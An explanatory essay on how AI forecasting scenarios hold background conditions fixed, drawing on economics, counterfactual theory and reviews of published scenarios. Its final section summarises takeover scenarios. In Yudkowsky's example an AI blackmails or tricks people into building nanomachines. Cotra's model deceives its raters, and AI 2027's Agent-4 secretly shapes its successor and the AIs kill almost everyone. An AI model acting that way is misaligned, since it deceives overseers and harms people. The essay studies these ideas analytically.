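# Single-factor thinking in scenarios of transformative AI and its track record

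## What a single-factor scenario varies and what it holds fixed

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often write scenarios, which are connected accounts of how the coming years or decades could unfold. Critics fault some of these scenarios for making the leading AI system vastly more capable while leaving competing developers, other technologies, governments, firms and the public roughly as they are today.

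Suppose a company builds an AI system that does AI research about as well as the company's own staff. The company sets the system to work on its successor, the successor works faster, and within a few months the company has a system far more capable than any person. During those months no other company gets close, nobody repairs the computer networks that the system might break into, no legislature passes a law, and the public hears nothing. The rest of the world has barely changed by the end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, describes a scenario of roughly this shape, in which a single project's capabilities quickly outpace the rest of the world. It calls the scenario "FOOM", a name taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

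A *single-factor scenario* changes one factor greatly and keeps the background conditions roughly as they were. The *background conditions* are everything in the scenario other than the leading AI's capability. *Co-evolving change* is change in these conditions alongside the main factor, whether or not the main factor causes it. Examples include a rival laboratory copying the leader's method and a war breaking out for reasons unrelated to AI. Whether the conditions stay "roughly" as they were is a matter of judgement, since a writer can let governments react but assume that rivals make no progress. It therefore helps to ask which conditions change, how far, and what reason the writer gives for holding the others fixed.

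### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as technological change and prices. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Writers on AI use the word more loosely. The AI Futures Project has called *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI systems come to automate AI research, "a descriptive forecast". Here, a scenario may therefore come with or without a probability.

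A *forecast* is a claim about the future that someone can later check, ideally with a date and a probability attached. For example, in a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, though this forecast is hard to score. A detailed scenario contains dozens of such claims, but its narrative has to follow one path, which hides how sure the writer is of each. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that it is awkward to write into a story that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability".

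A recommendation can look exactly like a scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes the American and Chinese governments acting to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, the authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. If no such deal is made, that will not be a failed prediction. But the plan relies on many smaller forecasts about what companies, voters and generals would do once a deal was in force, and a critic can fairly ask whether it holds those people's behavior fixed as circumstances change.

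### Transformative AI and takeoff

*Transformative AI* means AI that would bring about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky's essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". Usage has also drifted. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that some people already applied the term to existing systems, and proposed three grades (narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative) to match different levels of societal change.

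The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry defines the term by AI's effects on the economy, state power and international security. Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) refer instead to what a system can do. A writer who describes only how capable a system becomes has therefore not yet described transformative AI, because the transformation consists of changes in those background conditions.

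*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues compare two measures of its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used elapsed time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth, and called a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. The choice of measure matters for single-factor scenarios because Bostrom's allows a takeoff to happen inside one company's data centres while nothing else changes, whereas Christiano's slow takeoff requires firms and workers to be producing far more before the steepest part begins.

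### The background conditions

Recent events explain why critics raise rival developers more readily than any other condition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says the release helped end America's uncontested lead. Sarma and colleagues recount that later that year four laboratories released major models within 25 days, and each briefly topped the benchmark tables.

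A writer who leaves the rivals behind needs to explain why that pattern stops. One possible explanation is the shape of the growth curve. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the existing ratios of power persist, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every four months and the runner-up trails by two months. The leader is then always 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times as capable. Now suppose capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the time in months and growth accelerates sharply as t approaches some date T. The same two-month lag gives a ratio of 1 + 2/(T − t), which is about 1.2 with a year to go and 3 with a month to go. The runner-up in this second case keeps improving and stays exactly two months behind, but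 it still falls far behind in capability.

Other technologies matter too, especially defensive ones. An AI that finds flaws in software is most alarming if the software stays unchanged. If the software's owners run a similar system first and fix the flaws it finds, either attackers or defenders could end up with the advantage. Robotics matters because it can limit the speed of physical change. Cognitive ability alone does not build factories, so an account of rapid physical change has to include the machines that would carry it out.

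Government policy and law can change within a couple of years, even without superintelligence. The Government Office for Science describes a shift in American AI policy from putting safety first to a "growth-first" approach, citing White House documents from 2023 and 2025. On adoption, the same office reports that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, to about 800 million. Such figures measure how many people have tried a tool, but are much weaker evidence of how far firms have rebuilt their work around it.

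Public opinion and labour are a separate condition. When the Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in 2026, it separated worker displacement from AI adoption, because how widely people use AI and how it affects jobs are different matters. Displaced workers also vote and organise, and Sarma and colleagues list labour opposition and movements for a pause among the forces that could slow deployment, however capable the systems are.

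Finally, there are outside shocks, which can start for reasons unrelated to AI. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war over the island could cut off the leading developer's chip supply halfway through a takeoff. Sarma and colleagues cite a Taiwan contingency as the sort of event governments should plan for fully even when they think it unlikely, and they want planners to treat AGI the same way. The two could also happen together, which separate plans would not cover.

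### Three ways of holding a factor fixed

No writer can vary everything, and leaving a factor alone is not in itself an error. Much depends on how the writer does it.

The most open way to hold a factor fixed is to state it in a baseline, as the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) routinely does. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the office does not try to predict how Congress might amend existing laws, so its projections generally assume that current law stays in place. On that assumption, CBO (2026) projected federal debt at 120 percent of GDP in 2036. Lawmakers can measure a bill against that figure, and a later change in the law would not show that the office had miscalculated. CBO also states what its cost estimates for bills hold fixed. A conventional estimate lets people and institutions respond to a bill but keeps the size of the economy unchanged,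 and Congress can ask for a "dynamic" analysis that lets the economy change as well.

Some work on AI also states openly what it varies or holds fixed. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* offers three projections for the next 36 months "differentiated solely by the speed of capability progress". Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and they list credit tightening, public backlash and regulation among the developments that could invalidate this assumption.

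A tacit assumption is harder to deal with, because the writer has not noticed making it. In an essay, the AI Futures Project gives an example from its own drafting. The writers wanted their story to include a pause agreed by the United States and China, then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist. They had advanced diplomacy without advancing verification, so they added a crash programme for it to an earlier part of the story. The essay also criticises proposals to retrain workers whom AI displaces, because they let the labour market adjust but hold AI fixed, although an AI able to do all knowledge work might soon do many of the new jobs too. As a check, the essay suggests asking whether the world of the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests. This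 check exposes many tacit assumptions, but it relies on the writer's idea of those interests. A reader who commented on *AI 2040* objected that the plan assumed political leaders would have accepted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that it never considered an American government that simply took over the AI companies.

The remaining way is to leave a factor out on purpose so that people can test policies against the scenario. Climate researchers do this with their shared socio-economic pathways, a family of scenarios about population, growth and technology. According to the IPCC, these contain no climate policy by design, and researchers add policy assumptions separately to see what follows. The Government Office for Science likewise leaves British policy out of its AI scenarios. This kind of scenario can overlap with a stated baseline, but its purpose is different.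 CBO assumes existing law continues so that it has one standard of comparison, whereas the designers of a policy test leave out the factor their readers control and let much of the rest of the world vary. Leaving policy out is not a forecast that governments will do nothing.

### From a capability to a changed society

Holding background conditions fixed misleads readers most when they infer what the world will look like from what an AI can do. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, usefully distinguish three stages. A capability *exists* when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people have worked that capability into widely used products and routines. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable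 at a significant scale. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

The claim that by some year an AI will be able to do everything a lawyer does at a desk is a claim about what AI can do. For that to lead to a world with few lawyers, firms must buy the system, courts must accept its filings, insurers must cover its mistakes, clients must trust it, and the profession must fail to obtain a law against it. Each step is a change in a background condition, and a reader who skips them mistakes a claim about capability for one about its effect on the profession. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 seemed to place capability and its effects far apart. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour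 2116. Some of that gap comes from how the questions were worded, but full automation also requires economic deployment, which the earlier milestone does not.

How long these steps will take is uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* also treats the intervals between creation, deployment and transformation as significant uncertainties. A writer who ignores the obstacles to adoption will expect transformation too soon, while one who assumes adoption will stay at its present pace may expect it too late.

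### Three questions and the evidence for each

The complaint about single-factor scenarios combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether published AI scenarios really hold the background conditions fixed. Readers can settle most of this from the texts, provided they separate stated baselines and policy tests from tacit assumptions. Another is whether a scenario is right to hold those conditions fixed. Assuming that rivals don't change could be justified if takeoff is fast enough, but the evidence for that has to come from theory and from arguments about how quickly rivals, defences and politics respond.

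Determining whether past technology forecasts failed for this reason requires forecasts that somebody has graded. The evidence has to identify the cause of each error and include the forecasts that succeeded. Some forecasts fail because the technology arrives late or never, and considering governments or competitors would not have prevented those errors. Sarma and colleagues note that the AGI field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate, so older technologies have to stand in for it, along with the few AI scenarios whose dates have passed.

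People who vary several factors together may not get better results, even if neglect of background conditions has ruined many forecasts, because each added factor is another chance to be wrong. If a scenario needs six developments, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 26 percent. "Better results" can also mean either better decisions or more accurate forecasts. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* presents scenario planning as a way to prepare for several futures and find the right questions to forecast, which is different from assigning accurate probabilities. Experiments that compare planners who use scenarios with planners who don't provide evidence about the quality of decisions, while forecasting tournaments, where people put numbers on questions that later resolve, provide evidence about accuracy.

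## When isolating one factor is justified

Suppose a writer wants to know how some outcome Y, such as the number of successful cyberattacks, will differ once AI is far more capable. Capability rises from C₀ to C₁ over the period. The background conditions start in today's state, B₀. Without the new AI they would have reached a state B₁, and with it they reach B₂. The whole change in the outcome is then the sum of these parts:

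- the direct effect of capability: Y(C₁, B₀) − Y(C₀, B₀)
- the effect of background changes that would have happened anyway: Y(C₁, B₁) − Y(C₁, B₀)
- the effect of background changes that the capability causes: Y(C₁, B₂) − Y(C₁, B₁)

The middle terms cancel, which leaves Y(C₁, B₂) − Y(C₀, B₀). A single-factor scenario includes only the direct effect, which approximates this total well if the other parts are small or happen to offset each other. Otherwise, the direct effect can have the wrong sign.

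### The direct effect and the total effect

Take a country whose hospitals face 1,000 attempted break-ins to their computer networks each year, of which 10 percent succeed. A new AI triples the number of attempts. The hospitals had already scheduled a replacement of old equipment, which cuts the success rate to 8 percent. They also use the AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, which cuts it to 2 percent. (All the numbers are invented.)

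| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Break-ins | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | |
| The AI arrives and nothing else changes | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | +200 |
| The scheduled replacement goes ahead | 3,000 | 8% | 240 | −60 |
| Hospitals also use the AI for repairs | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | −180 |

The direct effect is 200 more break-ins, and the total effect is 40 fewer. Without the AI there would have been 80 break-ins, so the AI itself accounts for a drop of 20. This doesn't show that defenders win, because whether break-ins rise or fall depends on how well the hospitals respond, which a scenario with a fixed background leaves out. If the repairs had brought the success rate down only to 5 percent, there would have been 150 break-ins, and the single-factor scenario would have correctly predicted a rise but exaggerated its size.

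The parts also interact, so a writer cannot always work out the direct effect first and add the background afterwards as a small correction. The new equipment prevents 60 break-ins a year with the AI but would have prevented only 20 without it, because there would have been fewer attempts to stop.

Virmajoki, in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), gives a real case in which direct and total effects differ. On the western front of the First World War, each side countered the other's offensives, so the positions didn't move. An offensive would have gained ground if it had met no response, so its direct effect was large, but its total effect was close to nothing. Virmajoki thinks it can be interesting to ask about either effect, as long as the writer specifies which. A reader who wants to know what the world will be like needs the total effect.

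### What economists hold fixed

Economists face the same choice. In *partial equilibrium* analysis, they calculate the price and quantity in one market while holding incomes and prices in other markets fixed. In *general equilibrium* analysis, they solve for all markets together, so a change in one can affect the others, which can in turn affect the first. The Congressional Budget Office's conventional and dynamic estimates differ in a similar way.

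If one company replaces its 50 bookkeepers with software, the bookkeepers look for other work and hardly affect what other clerks earn. If every company does it in the same year, so many people apply for the remaining office jobs that wages there fall. Customers also spend the money they save from cheaper bookkeeping on other things, and the firms that sell those things hire. Partial analysis, which holds the rest of the economy fixed, works well for the single company but badly for the economy-wide change. As a rule of thumb, economists can use it when the part that changes is small compared with the rest of the economy. Transformative AI is by definition not small, although an early and narrow use of AI might be.

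Letting everything adjust does not solve the problem if the modeller is wrong about how people adjust. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this criticism, now known as the *Lucas critique*, of the statistical models that economists then used to advise governments. The models assumed that people would keep behaving as they had in the past, but people had chosen that behaviour to suit the policy of the time and would change it when the policy changed.

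The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6 percent when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 6, unemployment falls to 4 percent. An economist who studies that episode might advise the government to accept 6 percent inflation permanently in exchange for more jobs. But workers and firms would come to expect 6 percent and write it into their wage agreements, and unemployment would return to 6 percent while inflation stayed at 6 percent.

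A scenario writer who assumes that governments will keep ignoring AI because they ignore it now makes a crude form of this mistake. A writer who assumes that governments will respond to AI at the same pace as they did to the internet may also be making it, because the stakes looked lower then. Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. Some econometricians argue that when the world keeps changing unpredictably, sensible people rely on robust rules of thumb, which do not usually change with policy. If legislators and managers do the same, their habits could outlast the conditions that produced them.

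### The case for one change at a time

There is still good reason to change one thing at a time, because each added detail can only lower the probability of a story. People in experiments nevertheless often judge the more detailed story more likely.

It is also easier to trace the effects of one change. If a story changes the AI, the chip supply and the American president at once and ends in a war, the reader cannot tell which change mattered. Five background conditions with two possible outcomes each already make 32 possible worlds. Virmajoki points out that once the effects of a change branch far enough, following every path becomes practically impossible.

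The economist Robin Hanson used this method for a whole book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that people can cheaply make "ems", computer models of scanned human brains. He then repeatedly applies "standard consensus science" to predict the details of a world with ems, and combines the predictions into one self-consistent scenario. When he has to choose an assumption, he picks either the most likely one or one simple enough to allow further analysis. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

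In a passage quoted in Baum's *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), Hanson writes that "such straightforward scenario construction seems taboo among many professional futurists today". He says they prefer a modest number of story-like scenarios spread across the main uncertainties. Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, doubted that futurists were so hostile to the method. Hanson considers his scenario the most likely one if ems arrive at all, and he offers it as a baseline for others to vary.

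Hanson also defended the approach in an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Someone who builds a large and unusual picture of the future can easily lose touch with reality, so he confined his contrariness to "taking this one big assumption and working out its details" with theories that most specialists accept. He compared making simplifying assumptions to looking for the keys under the lamppost, which in his view is what theorists usually do. He also described the new era after it had settled down because he expected that to be easier to understand than the transition. Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, reports his view that even an improbable scenario deserves its own book if it is at least 1 percent likely.

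All this supports changing one thing in the premise of a scenario, but not keeping the consequences small. In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to near the cost of running an em, cities are rebuilt around cooling pipes, and law, war, marriage and religion all change. On The Jim Rutt Show, he complained that the television series *Black Mirror* uses an em "for one little thing" and leaves the rest of the world familiar, even though ems would disrupt society as much as the industrial revolution did. *The Age of Em* is therefore not a single-factor scenario by the definition used here.

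Still, Hanson holds some conditions fixed, for reasons that vary in quality. His theory is that people's values became more liberal over the last few centuries because they grew richer, so when ems earn subsistence wages he lets their values move back towards those of farmers. Where he has no theory, he assumes that present practices continue, which is why he expects ems to swear. He also assumed, judging by their past rate of progress, that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. This assumption about a rival technology has held up poorly, because other kinds of AI have since advanced much faster than brain emulation. Hanson also thinks that humans who own part of the em economy could stay rich, which assumes that ems will keep respecting human property. Baum objects that beings so much smarter than humans, and so keen on profit, could surely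 trick or threaten humans out of their property.

Hanson claimed only modest usefulness for his analysis. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his estimate that it would usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent in any case. If those minimums were exact, and the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, his estimate would imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. The reviewer still found the level of detail odd. Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, argued on Econlib (2016) that if even one founding assumption is wrong, at least 90 percent of the details are too. He wished that Hanson had spent far more time defending the foundations. Caplan's objection applies to any long scenario built on one premise, because even details that follow well from the premise fail if it is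 wrong.

Hanson planned to treat AI in the same way. In a 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, *AI as Software Broad Analysis*, he proposed analysing a world of AI software under stated assumptions, including that no single actor dominates. An equally careful analysis that assumed a single dominant developer could reach a very different world, so the method doesn't establish which assumption to start from.

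### "Nothing else changes" is also a conjunction

The argument that detail lowers probability favours scenarios that leave background conditions open. Assuming that the background stays the same adds a detail about every condition in it. Suppose that rivals, defensive technology, government policy, business adoption and public opinion each have an 80 percent chance of staying roughly the same during a takeoff. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, which leaves a chance of about 67 percent that at least one changes.

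There is some justification for assuming a fixed background. If each of five conditions has an independent 20 percent chance of changing, the most probable single outcome is that none of them changes, at 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. That is four times the probability that one particular condition changes and the other four don't (0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8 percent). A writer who picks the likeliest value for each condition in turn will therefore assume that nothing else changes. But there are five ways for exactly one condition to change, with a combined probability of 41 percent, and the probability that at least one changes is about 67 percent.

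The five conditions aren't independent. If they always changed together, the chance that all five stayed the same would be 80 percent. If a change in one made changes in the others less likely, that chance could be as low as zero. In a more realistic case, the conditions share a cause. For example, the world might be calm with 75 percent probability, giving each condition a 95 percent chance of staying the same, and turbulent with 25 percent probability, giving each a 35 percent chance. Each condition still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five stay the same rises from 33 percent under independence to 58 percent.

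Correlation among the conditions helps the writer of a single-factor scenario only if the cause of the turbulence has nothing to do with AI. A sudden leap in AI capability, which the scenario takes as its premise, is an obvious candidate for that cause. If the leap raises the probability of turbulence from 25 to 80 percent, the chance that all five conditions stay unchanged falls to about 16 percent. In the turbulent case, more than three of the five change on average.

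### Which facts a writer may keep

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a more basic problem in the 1940s. If nobody struck a dry match, it seems true that it would have lit if somebody had. We reach that conclusion by keeping some facts about the actual situation, such as that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. But the match also didn't light. Somebody who keeps that fact and gives up the dryness can argue, just as validly, that if the match had been struck, it would not have been dry.

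Goodman proposed that one may keep only the facts that are *cotenable* with the supposition, meaning facts that would still have been true if the supposition had been true. He saw that this is circular, because what would still have been true is what one was trying to find out. In practice people avoid the circle by relying on a theory of how the thing works, and they have a good theory of how matches work. Suppose the government leaves a certain company alone today, and a writer imagines that the company has a system able to break into any computer in the world. Whether the writer may still assume that the government leaves the company alone depends on a theory of how governments behave when a private company acquires such a power, and theories of that kind are much less reliable.

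The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin tried to give historians workable rules in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They asked for a clearly specified cause and outcome, and for principles connecting the two that could hold true alongside each other and the supposition. They also proposed a *minimal-rewrite rule*, which says the supposition should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible and so rules out, for example, supposing that Napoleon had missiles.

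Tetlock and Belkin illustrate cotenability with a dispute about railroads. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that without railroads, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. One principle offered in support was that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years earlier should also predict railroads.

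Virmajoki thinks it is too strict to require that principles fit the supposition. If a bacterial culture that doubles every hour had contained 8,000 cells at some point instead of 4,000, we can still work out that it would have contained 16,000 an hour later, even though its growth rate made 8,000 impossible at that time. We change that fact directly and keep the theories as they are.

That seems right for explaining the past, but a forecaster has a different task. Virmajoki's own example is whether he would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. He would have if the children had finished the oatmeal, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. He regards the question of how the oatmeal came to be missing as a distraction, since he only wants to know what its absence would have caused. A forecaster does have to ask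 how a leap in AI capability came about, because the leap will have causes that may also help rivals. If it came from a published technique and a larger supply of chips, rivals probably have most of the ingredients too, though they may not if it came from a secret discovery. The assumption that the leader leaps ahead while its rivals stay where they are fits a secret discovery much better, so a scenario that doesn't specify the leap's origin leaves out the reason for its most important assumption.

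The minimal-rewrite rule needs similar care. It limits what a writer may change in the premise, but not what may follow. Virmajoki does not accept it as a universal rule even for history, though he grants that far-fetched suppositions are hard to evaluate because there are no comparable cases to learn from. The future has no established facts to preserve. The nearest equivalent is the course that events were already taking, including elections, chip factories under construction and laws due to come into force. The smallest rewrite of 2030 therefore starts from the world that this course would have produced by then, which is B₁ in the decomposition above. A writer who starts from today's world has already made a change by leaving out several years of ordinary events.

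### The argument from speed

If AI capability goes from human-level to far beyond it in months, while laws, firms and alliances take years to change, then treating them as fixed is a fair approximation for as long as the takeoff lasts. Physicists and engineers routinely make the same kind of approximation, treating slow-changing quantities as constants while they work out how the fast-changing ones behave.

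In a simple model, a background condition moves towards its new state at a rate proportional to the distance left, with a typical adjustment time τ. After a time t it has covered a share 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance. In a takeoff of six months, a condition with an adjustment time of five years covers about 10 percent, so ignoring the change does little harm. A condition with an adjustment time of six months covers 63 percent, and one with an adjustment time of a month covers nearly all of it. Ignoring such changes is therefore reasonable for slow conditions, such as treaties and the rebuilding of whole industries, but not for fast ones. A software company can send out a repair within days, and a rival that already has similar chips and staff may need only a few months to copy a method.

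AI may speed up the background as well. If AI makes some kind of adjustment ten times faster, its timescale falls from five years to six months, and the share completed during the takeoff rises from 10 to 63 percent. Showing that AI moves fast therefore does not by itself justify treating the background as fixed, because what matters is how fast AI moves relative to the background.

How well the reply works depends on who has the AI and what is slowing the others down. The argument from speed is strongest while only the company that built the system has it, because only that company speeds up. Once rivals and defenders have systems nearly as good, they can speed up much the same work. AI does less for processes that follow a calendar or need people's consent. It can draft a bill in a minute, but a legislature still has to vote on it, and AI cannot bring an election forward.

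Slow institutions can also act suddenly. In the model above, every condition adjusts smoothly, but some government actions, such as sending police to a data centre, either happen or don't. In March 2020 many governments closed schools and borders within weeks using powers they already had, although new legislation on that scale would normally have taken years. Governments could make such emergency decisions even during a short takeoff, provided they know it is happening.

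Hanson's ems are an extreme test of the argument from speed. Many of them think a thousand times faster than people, and their era may last only a year or two on the calendar, so he supposes that human lives don't change greatly in that time. The argument may well hold for human institutions. But the ems experience that time as millennia, and their own firms, cities, courts and politics change at their speed. Most economic activity in Hanson's scenario takes place inside these new institutions. Somebody who kept the human background fixed and looked no further would be right about the humans but would miss nearly everything else. AI systems that trade, negotiate and do research with one another could also develop fast-changing institutions of their own, though whether they do would depend on how much people let them run.

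Even when a scenario has a fast takeoff, its writer still has to think about the years before it. Suppose the takeoff is three years away and lasts six months. By the time it starts, a condition with a five-year adjustment time will have moved about 45 percent of the way to the level toward which earlier, weaker AI systems were pushing it. A writer may reasonably hold background conditions fixed for those six months, but should set them at the values expected three years from now.

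## What published AI scenarios let change

To check whether published scenarios hold the background fixed, one can code each of the six background conditions as "changes", "fixed, stated" or "fixed, unstated". The conditions are rival developers, defensive and other technologies, governments, firms and adoption, public opinion and labour, and outside shocks. A condition changes if it is clearly different at the end of the scenario than at the start.

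The early arguments about superintelligence fit the complaint about single-factor thinking fairly well. Most of the recent scenarios don't, because rivals, governments and firms change a good deal in them. The factor they most often leave out is outside shocks.

### One new system in today's world

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* gives an example of how an AI might get from thinking to acting in the physical world. The AI works out how proteins fold and designs some that will assemble into tiny machines. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive. Such laboratories, couriers and gullible people all existed in 2008, so the AI is the only new thing in the scenario.

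Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration of speed rather than a forecast, but the story leaves out how the world could change before a general AI arrived. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached high accuracy in 2020, and its developers have since published predictions for some 200 million proteins. Many companies that make DNA also began to screen their orders. A general AI would now arrive in a world that already has AlphaFold and some defences against its misuse.

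Bostrom was more careful in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the leading project could get far enough ahead to take control of the world, and his answer depended on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days, a second project is unlikely to be going through it at the same time, but if it lasts years, several may be. Bostrom thus gives a reason why rival projects stay behind, and critics can challenge it by disputing the speed.

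The researcher Ben Garfinkel made an influential criticism of these arguments. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018) accepted that AI could be transformative, but urged measured scepticism about what this implies for people's choices today. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the older arguments as relying on a "brain in a box" picture, in which AI has only modest effects on the world until one system goes, over a short period, from unremarkable to roughly human-level and beyond. Garfinkel thought it more likely that many systems of middling and uneven ability would come first. People would then meet smaller versions of the dangerous failures and have a chance to fix them, and the first very capable system would enter a world already full of other AI systems. Because his criticism is about how likely a sudden jump is, someone who still expects one can accept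 most of it and keep the older conclusion.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer tasks, with people rating its work. Alex learns to do whatever earns high ratings, including deceiving the raters when that works, and eventually copies of it are able to take control. Cotra explicitly assumed that developers race to train the most powerful models they can, and that their safety work goes little further than making the models behave well in everyday use. Her conclusion is conditional on that behaviour, as the title indicates, much as a budget office's baseline is conditional on current law.

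In the same year, Karnofsky named this approach *nearcasting*, which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in "a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's". He chose this assumption because it makes the questions concrete enough to work on. A nearcast rests on a single-factor premise, but the premise is explicit, so it misleads only readers who overlook it.

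### Two stories with dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and found it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that AI systems would then take over AI research and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. Much else changes in his account. Companies build towards a trillion-dollar computing cluster, China tries to catch up by building power plants and stealing secrets, and the American government is running a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

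Aschenbrenner also suggested that adoption might lag because fitting a half-capable AI into a business takes so much tedious work that firms may not have finished when an AI arrives that can simply do the job. He noted that China might be ready to invade Taiwan at about the time he expected AGI. His main story continues without a war, though, and workers and voters play little part in it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander wrote it, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the table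 below, a figure such as "3×" means that OpenBrain's algorithmic research goes three times as fast as it would without AI.

| Date | OpenBrain's AI | The rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agent-1 (1.5×) | Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind, and several match OpenBrain's previous public model |
| Mid 2026 | Agent-1 keeps improving | China begins to nationalise its AI research, and DeepCent is about six months behind |
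| Late 2026 | A version ten times cheaper goes on sale | The stock market has risen 30 percent in a year, junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January to February 2027 | Agent-2 (3×), which OpenBrain keeps to itself | China steals Agent-2, and American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail to do serious damage |
| March to June 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human programmer (4×, then 10×) | Officials tighten security at OpenBrain, and America's allies know little |
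| July to August 2027 | A smaller Agent-3 goes on sale | 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, rivals lobby to slow it down, and the Pentagon draws up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher (50×) | DeepCent is two months behind |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 shows signs of working against its makers | A whistleblower tells the press, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and officials join a committee overseeing OpenBrain |

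The ending then depends on one decision. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses. In 2028 Agent-5 goes on sale and transforms the economy, and both countries build zones where AI plans the factories and officials waive the rules. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, but the AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

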